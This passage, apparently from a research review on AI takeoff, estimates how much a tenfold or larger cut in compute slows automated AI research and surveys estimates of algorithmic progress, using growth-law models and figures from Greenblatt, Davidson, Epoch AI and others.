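The mistake would be the value of α used for Bob. If we start the formula from today's company and give Bob a ten-thousandth of its labour, unlimited labour would make progress more than 10,000 times as fast as Bob's, even with ρ at −0.4. Davidson replied along these lines. Nobody in Bob's position would pay for more compute, because Bob could not use what he had. But companies today pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither labour nor compute seems to be abundant.

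That supports a rough balance but not an α of exactly 0.5, and small changes in α change the ceiling a lot. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes 59 to 75% of research spending at leading laboratories. In a competitive market, that share would equal α. With ρ at −0.2, an α in that range lowers the ceiling from 32 to between 4 and 14.

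A larger compute share, α, matters even if there is no ceiling. With ρ at 0 and compute's share at two thirds, doubling AI labour has only a third of the effect of doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the returns to software R&D to a third and puts all their estimates below 1. Forethought assumed equal shares in its central estimate of r, which is 1.2. Raising compute's share to two thirds would reduce that estimate to 0.8 if nothing else changed. If experiments need less compute as software improves, that would offset some of the reduction.

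Spending shares may overstate the importance of compute, however. A company can always buy more chips, but it cannot hire people who think ten times as fast. Its budget therefore reflects how much it values additional ordinary workers, not how much it would value the faster labour that automated research would supply.

Greenblatt also argued from history against a low ρ. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, and human labour by only three or four. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly worthless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but they did not. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a ρ below −0.2 when K means raw compute. The evidence is much weaker when K means the number of near-frontier experiments,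 because that number has changed far less.

### A company with slower and fewer staff

In the 2025 post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt asked how much a company would lose from a decrease in labour, rather than how much it would gain from a huge increase. He compared three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute in total.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
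|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | today's mix | the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its 50 years stand for one calendar year of work by AIs that think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's staff have only a week to think, so they are in effect 50 times slower than NormalCorp's.

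Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if a loss of labour slows progress at least tenfold, a similar gain should speed it up by about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. To allow for wasted parallel work, he gives AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's headcount but cuts SlowCorp's only to a fifth of it. Under his assumptions, each difference in headcount changes the effective labour force by a factor of about three.

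The argument's weak point is inferring that much more labour would help a lot because much less would hurt a lot. In the constant-elasticity formula with ρ at −0.4, cutting labour a hundredfold makes progress 25 times slower, while raising it a hundredfold makes progress only 4 times faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on the gains from extra labour can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt recognises this possibility and compares it to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the crop but having a hundred times more than needed adds little.

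He answers with another thought experiment, in which aliens have our computers but think 50 times more slowly, and their researchers are only as good as our median. They could make the same argument for a low ceiling, but they would be wrong, because a labour force like ours would speed up their progress a great deal. Unless we have a specific reason to think the gains run out at the human level, we should not assume we can judge this better than they can.

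We have some information that the aliens would lack. Human researchers complain about a shortage of compute, whereas researchers as slow as the aliens might have more than they could use. Davidson made this point in the discussion of his post, but he also doubted that extra compute would be useless to the aliens, since computers could search through many designs automatically. He thought the alien example was probably the best argument against a ceiling set by near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

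A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that today's research methods are not designed for SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 H100s per researcher. A company that had always worked with that ratio would have automated much more of its experimentation and would do better than Greenblatt imagines. The loss from having slow staff would then be smaller, and so would the gain inferred by symmetry. The thought experiment makes a very low ceiling harder to believe, but the figure of 20 rests on Greenblatt's judgement.

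### When researchers and experiments share the same chips

Most of these arguments ignore the computation that AI labour requires. One of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Greenblatt, is that enough AIs could in principle replace an experiment by doing all of its arithmetic in their heads. This would be self-defeating for a project short of chips, because the AIs would use far more computation than the experiment.

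Whitfill and Wu write research labour in a way that includes this cost:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the human staff, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, A is software efficiency, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. Greenblatt assumes that software has improved enough for ten H100s to run one top researcher at 50 times human speed, and that a project uses a fifth of its compute to run these researchers. A project with compute equal to 87,000 H100s, a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, could then run about 1,700 such researchers and keep the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s for experiments and training.

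If AI supplies practically all the labour and the project loses nine tenths of its chips, K and L both fall to a tenth. Y then also falls to a tenth, whatever the value of ρ. Substitution cannot help, because neither input has become more plentiful relative to the other. The value of ρ affects whether progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating, but it has little bearing on the immediate loss from a proportional cut. The pace of progress may fall by less than Y, because a smaller workforce duplicates less of its own work.

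The result differs if experiment compute matters only relative to the size of the largest training run. A project that loses nine tenths of its chips can make its training runs ten times smaller and run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Greenblatt estimates that a thousandfold cut in training compute sets a project back by slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, so a tenfold cut would set it back by nearly a year and a half at ordinary human speed, and less if AI has sped up the research. This approach works only if the methods the project still needs show their value in smaller runs.

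A cut in compute reduces Y less when humans supply more of the labour, because they do not run on chips. If people supplied all the labour before the cut, a tenfold loss of experiment compute would reduce Y by a factor of 3.2 with ρ at 0, or 4.1 with ρ at −0.4, taking α as 0.5. If people supplied half and AI the rest, the AI labour would also fall tenfold, and the factors would be 4.3 and 4.9. Both factors approach 10 as the human share of labour approaches zero.

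In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) shows how a shortage of chips can also limit the benefit of automation. He leaves out experiments and models how a project should divide human and AI labour among many research tasks. When AI learns to do more tasks, the project has to spread the same compute over all of them. Beyond a certain point, each automated task gets so little AI labour that people have to help with it again. Further automation then adds nothing until software becomes more efficient.

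A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AIs that do the work of 9,000 more. In Tadepalli's model, automation helps this company until AI can do 90% of the tasks. After a tenfold cut in compute, the AIs do the work of only 900 people, and automation stops helping at 47%. If AI can already do more than 90% of the tasks, the cut reduces total labour from the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to 1,900, a factor of 5.3. The human researchers offset less of the cut as software improves. If software became ten times as efficient in both cases, the full-sized company would have the equivalent of 91,000 researchers and the reduced one 10,000, a factor of 9.1.

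## How much slower takeoff runs with a tenth of the compute

If a project loses nine tenths of its chips after AI has taken over its research, its rate of discovery falls by less than a factor of ten, because a smaller workforce duplicates less of its own work. The project also has fewer chips for training new models with what it discovers, which adds to the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two effects together slow takeoff by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

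### Software progress on fewer chips

It is easiest to leave training out at first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, multiplies a project's compute by its software efficiency to get the amount of AI labour, and puts the result into the growth law for software. With K for the project's compute, this gives

growth rate of S = a × K^λ × S^(λ−β)

Ord's version leaves out experiments. Adding them changes how the growth rate depends on S, but K^λ stays the same as long as experiments and AI labour shrink in the same proportion.

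Because K only multiplies the growth rate, a project with a tenth of the compute goes through the same sequence of improvements, but each takes 10^λ times as long. With λ at 0.6, Forethought's central value, that is a factor of four. Four doublings of software efficiency that take a large project 108 days would take the small one about 430. The factor is the same whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, so estimating it doesn't require knowing whether r is above 1.

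With a tenth of the compute, software progress would be ten times slower if λ were 1 and 2.5 times slower if λ were 0.4. The slowdown depends only on λ, which past data do little to constrain.

### From software to capability

The July 2026 post behind the sixfold estimate adds training. It measures the capability of a project's best model by E, the effective compute that has gone into training it. T is the number of operations the training hardware performs per year, and S is software efficiency. Training adds to E at the rate

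dE/dt = T × S

Earlier models, including the group's own, instead multiplied all the training compute used so far by current software efficiency. Under that rule, a model's effective compute would jump from 100 to 300 as soon as the company's researchers found methods three times as efficient, even without further training. Losing chips would then do little harm, since software accounts for most progress. The new rule applies an efficiency gain only to training done after the discovery.

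The new rule is more realistic for changes to the training method, but too strict for improvements such as better tools and instructions, which can make an existing model more useful with almost no training. If much of the remaining progress came from such improvements, the sixfold estimate would be too high.

The growth rate of capability, g, is T × S divided by E. The growth rate of a ratio equals the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom. If h is the growth rate of T × S, then

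dg/dt = g × (h − g)

When a project loses nine tenths of its compute, T immediately falls tenfold while S and E stay the same, so g also falls tenfold. T is constant from then on, which makes h equal to the rate of software progress. That rate has also fallen, but by less than a factor of ten, so h is now larger than g, and g rises until it matches h.

For example, suppose a company's model has an effective compute of 100 and its software becomes ten times as efficient every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 2.3 per year. Training on the company's full fleet adds to effective compute at an initial rate of 230 per year, so g is also 2.3 and capability grows tenfold every year.

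After the cut, training adds only 23 per year and g falls to 0.23. If software progress becomes four times slower, h is about 0.58. At first, g rises by 0.23 × (0.58 − 0.23), or about 0.08 per year. It reaches about 0.45 after three years and then approaches 0.58. The table shows how long each tenfold gain takes if the rate of software progress stays constant in both cases.

| Gain in effective compute | Full fleet | A tenth of the fleet |
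|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 year | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 year | 4.0 years |

The first gain takes longest because the company's new training is small compared with its training before the cut. Once most of its effective compute comes from later training with better methods, capability grows about as fast as the software improves.

### The extra software a small project needs

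Without the cut, the company's model reaches an effective compute of 1,000 when its software is ten times as efficient as at the start. With the cut, the software has to be 23.5 times as efficient, because the company has fewer operations to train with. The example assumes that this extra efficiency is no harder to find, but in the growth law each improvement makes the next one more difficult.

The post's model includes this effect. If a small project has 1/k of the large project's compute, and its takeoff is N times slower as a result, then at any given capability it adds effective compute at 1/N of the large project's rate. It has only 1/k of the training hardware, so its software must be k/N times as efficient as the large project's was at that capability. With a tenfold cut in compute and a sixfold slowdown, that is about 1.7 times as efficient.

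If the cut alone makes research m times slower, the extra difficulty raises the slowdown to

N = m × (k/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

When all research inputs shrink together, m is k^λ, and the slowdown exponent p has a simple form:

p = (λ + β) / (1 + β)

If β is near zero, better software is easy to find, and takeoff slows only by a factor of k^λ, from the direct loss of research. If β is very large, software barely improves and the project has to make up for its lost training compute with time, so takeoff becomes k times slower. The table gives the slowdown from a tenfold cut for values in between.

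| λ | Direct slowdown of research | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Most of these combinations fall within the published interval, and several give a slowdown of about six. Estimates of r, which is λ/β, help to narrow them down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If λ is 0.6, these estimates imply a β of 0.5 to 0.32 and a slowdown of 5.4 to 5.0. A slowdown of six would require a λ between about 0.66 and 0.70. The evidence on r is therefore equally consistent with a fivefold and a sixfold slowdown.

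The formula also leaves out a benefit of the extra software. Methods that make training more efficient may also reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so the small project would have more than a tenth as many of them as the large project had at the same capability. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, which corresponds to an r of 1.5, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.2. If labour accounts for half of research input and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, the slowdown falls to 4.3.

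The post also runs simulations with the AI Futures Project's larger forecasting model, modified to include the new training rule, and draws many different values for the uncertain parameters. With every parameter at its median, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable the AI is when the cut happens. This shows that the formula approximates the larger model well, but not that the larger model is right.

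### From a tenfold to a thirtyfold cut

Expressed as slowdown exponents, the published estimate can also apply to compute cuts of other sizes. The central exponent is 0.78, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.90.

| Cut in compute | Low end (p = 0.54) | Central (p = 0.78) | High end (p = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 times slower | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 times | 6 | 14 | 22 |

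Only the tenfold row is a published estimate. The thirtyfold row is an extrapolation that assumes each further cut has the same proportional effect as the first. Its range of 6 to 22 reflects the uncertainty in the tenfold estimate but not the risk that this assumption is wrong.

The assumption is most likely to fail when a project keeps staff who don't need chips to work. As its compute shrinks, experiments become scarcer relative to labour, so each further loss of experiments slows progress more. A thirtyfold cut would then slow takeoff by more than 14 times. But a project might respond to a severe shortage by switching to research that needs few experiments, which would reduce the slowdown. Covert projects may require extrapolating even further. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could secretly divert chips amounting to 0.1 to 1.4%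 of the world's AI compute.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that a leading company would gain about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates its research. At a sixth of that pace, a project with a tenth of the chips would gain about one order of magnitude. AI as a whole currently gains about 1.2 per year, so the small project would progress slightly more slowly than today's leading companies, even with fully automated research.

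Redwood Research also guesses that one order of magnitude of progress would provide three times as many AI copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better relative to the people in a profession. In a year, the leading company's AIs would improve by about seven standard deviations and the small project's by slightly more than one. Redwood calls these conversions speculative, and the gap between the two depends as much on the guess that the leading company would gain six orders of magnitude in a year as on the slowdown.

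### Whether takeoff speed is nearly proportional to compute

Tom Davidson discussed the same question in an online exchange about his simulation of an intelligence explosion. A reader expected progress after full automation to be roughly proportional to compute, with ten times the compute making it about eight times as fast. That is an exponent of 0.90, the high end of the AI Futures Project's interval.

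Davidson agreed, estimating that three times as much training compute would double the speed of progress, and that the extra compute for running AI researchers could raise the gain to a factor of three. If speed scales as a power of compute, these gains imply exponents of 0.63 and 1, so a tenfold cut in compute would slow takeoff by a factor of 4.3 to 10. The formula with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 gives a gain of 2.2 from three times the compute, near the lower end of his range.

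These were quick estimates made in a discussion by someone who uses the same kind of growth law, so they are not independent evidence for an exponent near 0.78. But they show that one can expect compute to have a strong effect and still believe, as Davidson does, that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

The reader had thought that they and Davidson disagreed because Davidson expected extra compute to add little to total progress. Davidson's example was a project that makes ten years' worth of progress in twelve months. With more compute, it might make the same progress in six months, but if r then fell below 1 and progress slowed sharply, it might make only eleven years' worth in total by the end of the year.

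A project with less compute could take twice as long to make ten years' worth of progress and still be only slightly behind at the end of the following year, because the leader would have slowed down by then. The slowdown factor measures the delay in reaching a given capability, so it can be large even when the gap in capability is small.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a lower exponent of 0.5. In its model of competition between AI companies, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. If compute stays constant during takeoff, having a tenth as much makes takeoff 3.2 times slower, which is just below the AI Futures Project's interval. Gan assumed this exponent for an illustrative scenario, so it is not evidence against the higher estimate.

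### Why the current rate of software progress matters

The AI Futures Project attributes most of its uncertainty about the slowdown to uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The current pace matters because it is evidence about β, even though the slowdown is a ratio and the pace affects both projects.

In the growth law, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also uses, faster past software progress from a given increase in research implies a lower β. If β is low, a project short of chips can develop the extra software it needs without much delay, but the delay grows as β rises.

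The table shows what different rates of software progress would imply, assuming that effective research effort, R^λ, has been doubling every year and that λ is 0.6.

| Gain in software efficiency per year | Implied β | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 times | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The July 2026 post puts software progress at perhaps tenfold a year, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. These rates imply different slowdowns even under the same growth law.

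In this simple version, however, the rate of software progress cannot explain the whole interval. With λ at 0.6, no value of β gives a slowdown below 4, so the low end of 3.5 is possible only if research depends less on compute. According to the post, this dependence is the other main source of uncertainty. The group estimated it by asking AI researchers how much a change in experiment compute would affect their progress.

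In the group's model, ten times more experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold today. Once AI labour is so plentiful that only experiments limit progress, the gain rises to about 4.5-fold. With β at 0.4, a 2.5-fold direct loss gives a 3.7-fold slowdown, and a 4.5-fold loss gives a 5.6-fold slowdown. The high central estimate therefore depends on experiments becoming the main constraint during takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

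### Changing the assumptions

The growth law suggests that a project would gain little by dividing its remaining chips differently instead of cutting every use in proportion. The best split between research and training depends on λ and β, not on the number of chips. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a project of any size should use 60% of its compute for research and 40% for training. A project that had been using 80% for research would progress only about 8% faster after switching to this split.

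Changing the order of the work might help more. A project with no customers does not need to keep releasing better models, so it could spend nearly all its compute on experiments for a few years and do most of its training at the end, with the best methods it has found. But until then its old model would have to do the research, and the project would lose the speedup from having better models do it.

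The sixfold estimate assumes the project keeps its human researchers, who reduce the slowdown more if the compute cut comes early. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally to research, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. A tenfold cut then slows progress by a factor of 3.2 if people do all the work, 3.6 if people and AI each supply half the labour, and 5.2 if AI supplies all of it. The AI Futures Project's simulations show a smaller difference because they give experiments more weight. When the cut comes two years before the automated coder milestone, the median slowdown falls only to about fivefold.

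People would remain important for longer if AI could not learn some research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI becomes so productive at the tasks it can do that the tasks only people can do limit the pace of research. Two companies with equal staff would then progress at more similar speeds, even if one had far fewer chips. A covert project may not benefit, because a large research staff would make it harder to hide.

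The data collected by Whitfill and Wu leave open whether experiments are useful only when they are close in size to the leading model. If so, a project cut to a tenth of its compute could run only a tenth as many experiments on its large model, because each would need as much compute as before. It could keep up its number of experiments by switching to a smaller model, but would then have to rebuild some of the capability it already had. It would also lose its main advantage in the sixfold estimate, which is that it keeps its large model and continues to improve it.

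*Starting algorithms.* Both projects in the comparison begin with the same software, but a covert project might steal a model without learning how the leading company trained it. If the project with a tenth of the fleet in the earlier example started with training methods a tenth as efficient as the leader's, and its software improved at the same rate, its first tenfold gain in effective compute would take 9.4 years instead of 5.5. In practice it would probably catch up faster, because repeating discoveries is easier than making new ones, especially when other companies publish their methods.

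Published methods could also help the project after it starts. If outsiders supply most of its software improvements, a shortage of experiments matters much less, and its main handicap is a lack of compute for training. According to the authors' replies under *Additional Research for Plan A*, this is why the plan lets legal projects grow their compute but restricts progress in algorithms, which can spread to a covert project in a way that the legal projects' chips cannot.

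The model assumes that every discovery improves training immediately, but some may require a new training run. Ord argues that models of intelligence explosions need to account more carefully for how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to a better successor. A project with few chips could keep making discoveries during a long run but might have to wait for the next run to use them. A run of the same size takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips, so an early discovery that required a new run would push the slowdown closer to tenfold.

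### The effect of stopping compute growth

Most takeoff forecasts assume that leading companies keep adding chips, but the sixfold comparison holds both projects' compute constant. Multiplying such a forecast by six therefore underestimates how long takeoff would take for a project that cannot add chips.

In the AI Futures Project's model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter values, going from automated coder to superintelligence takes 1.33 years if compute keeps growing. It takes about four years if compute stops growing at the start of 2029, about a year before the automated coder milestone in the original forecast. A sixfold slowdown on top of that would make it about 24 years, compared with eight if the slowdown applied to the original 1.33 years. This is only one set of parameters, but it suggests that stopping the growth of a project's compute can matter as much as taking away a large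 part of it.

Takeoff slows less if the project can replace its lost chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that takeoff from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI normally takes 18 months. Halving the share of compute that goes to research then lengthens takeoff only to 22.1 months. Applying the same equation to a tenfold cut gives about 33 months, or 1.8 times the normal length, compared with 3.2 times if compute were constant. A fleet that doubles every six months makes up for a tenfold loss in 20 months.

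The delay also depends on when the compute is cut. A reader of the July 2026 post had used the group's software assumptions to model military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading company's compute and damaged the chip supply. In that model, an early strike delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while a strike close to the end of training delayed it by six months. The model is rough, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic, since a sixfold slowdown adds five years when one year of work remains and only five months when one month remains.

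## How fast algorithms improve, and whether the gains need large-scale compute

The rate of software progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the sixfold figure, with published estimates ranging from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers also disagree about how much of that progress depended on increasingly large training runs, which matters a great deal for a project without the compute to do them.

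The rate also affects whether an intelligence explosion happens. Tadepalli ran his model of automated research many times with different values for each uncertain input, and progress on fixed hardware kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. That share was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

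### Measuring the fall in compute

Researchers measure software progress by how much the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls each year. One common method is to plot training compute against release date for models within a narrow band of capability, then fit a line. The other is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, with capability depending on both compute and date. Both methods require figures for each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a measure of capability that works for many years, but most benchmarks soon become too easy.

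Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of how badly line-fitting can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain would make compute efficiency improve 244-million-fold a year, but the gap reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

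The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models, judging each by how well it predicted text, and found a roughly 22,000-fold gain over about a decade. Much of the later work on the intelligence explosion relied on this figure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that never took the same test could be compared. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and stronger models score higher along an S-shaped curve. Their main estimate of software progress was sixfold a year, and two other ways of analysing the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

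In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team fitted lines to data and got a median improvement of 16-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites his work, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold across the literature.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of text prediction, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
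| Statistical model of benchmark scores, December 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 15 months |
| Direct comparison of models, same data | 10 times | 2 to 400 | 12 months |
| Simple regression, same data | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 9 months |
| Scher's median from fitted lines, December 2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | 10 months |
| Top of the published range | 60 times | | 7 months |

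Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI article, is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It includes improvements made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. None of the estimates fully captures these improvements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. One simple comparison supports the lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 five years earlier and does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

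The statistical models assume that every company has equally good software on any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the models cannot separate the effects of compute and methods, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true rate of improvement might be as little as a ninth of the one in the 2024 study.

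### Catching up and leading

The highest estimates mostly describe how quickly developers can match a level of performance that someone else has already reached. Matching is easier than getting there first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but training DistilBERT required BERT.

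Distillation lets developers reach a known level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't help a leading company reach a new level with the same compute. Catch-up progress can therefore be much faster than progress at the frontier. Distillation doesn't explain all of the fast progress, however, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Which rate applies to a small project depends on whether it has a better model to copy. A project that starts from nothing, and can train on the outputs of public models, benefits from the catch-up rate. At 16-fold a year, having a tenth of the compute delays it by only ten months in matching a given model. A project that already has the best model it can get has nobody to copy and must rely on the frontier rate, as in the sixfold comparison. Even a follower may progress more slowly than the catch-up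 rate suggests if leading companies keep their data and methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises this possibility for small developers in general.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against being reassured when estimates of algorithmic progress agree. He lists three sources in which the compute or cost for a given capability halves every six to eight months. Two are about training, but the third is about the cost of running a model, which he thinks has fallen mostly because of distillation. The difference matters for automated research because a project can use lower running costs to run more AI researchers, and more efficient training to build better ones.

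### How much comes from data

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a gain of about a millionfold between them. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from better data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and then to data written by other models for particular tasks. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new designs at DeepSeek and Google and the spread of a better training procedure called Muon.

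In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

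Multiplying the two gives 44, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is far below threefold a year. Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to show some of the gains, and they tested no data written by AI. They also think the main value of better recipes may have been to make larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment on small models does not measure that benefit.

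Data is a promising source of improvements for a project short of chips. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that much of this work is trying a different dataset and seeing how the model performs, which automated researchers could do well. Filtering out poor text may also help small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to spare. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data was better.

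### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If a new method saved the same fraction of compute in every training run, a small project would benefit as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how many past advances work this way.

The researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how each change affected the compute needed to predict text equally well. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Several other changes made almost no difference.

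If these gains had multiplied, they and the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer would together have cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Testing components one at a time probably exaggerates their value, since an old part may work worse in a modern model than it did among other old parts. Even after Gundlach and colleagues added generous figures from other studies for data and for methods they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

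They then trained each design at many sizes. A model's error falls as a power of the compute C used to train it:

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with early components and 0.093 for a modern one. A Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a hard one. The two Transformers' exponents are nearly equal, which suggests that the components added since 2017 help by about the same factor at every size tested.

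The second advance whose benefit grows with compute is Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide the training budget between model size and data. Developers had been following advice to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. This makes little difference in small runs but matters more as runs get larger.

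Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 trend value for training compute among notable models, though the most capable models of that year used far more. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two make up 88% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. On this account, progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came largely from two changes that became more valuable as training compute grew.

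The size of this effect is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at small scale. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

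The 2024 study also looked for changes in the exponents, and its data suggested they were negligible. The experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, because historical data rarely include old designs trained with new compute budgets. But scale cannot explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

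### Sorting methods into two kinds

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted seven well-known methods into two groups in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the preprint behind Epoch AI's guest article on algorithms. They called a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested five of the methods in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

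In each test, they trained a model for 50,000 steps with and without the method. The gain is the number of steps the ordinary model took divided by the number the modified model needed to perform equally well. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Classed as | Estimate from published results | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
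| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when running the model) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
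| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | independent | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as predicted, although neither produced a gain. But these figures don't fit the losses reported for the larger model. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the ordinary model, which by the team's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The trend with size may therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

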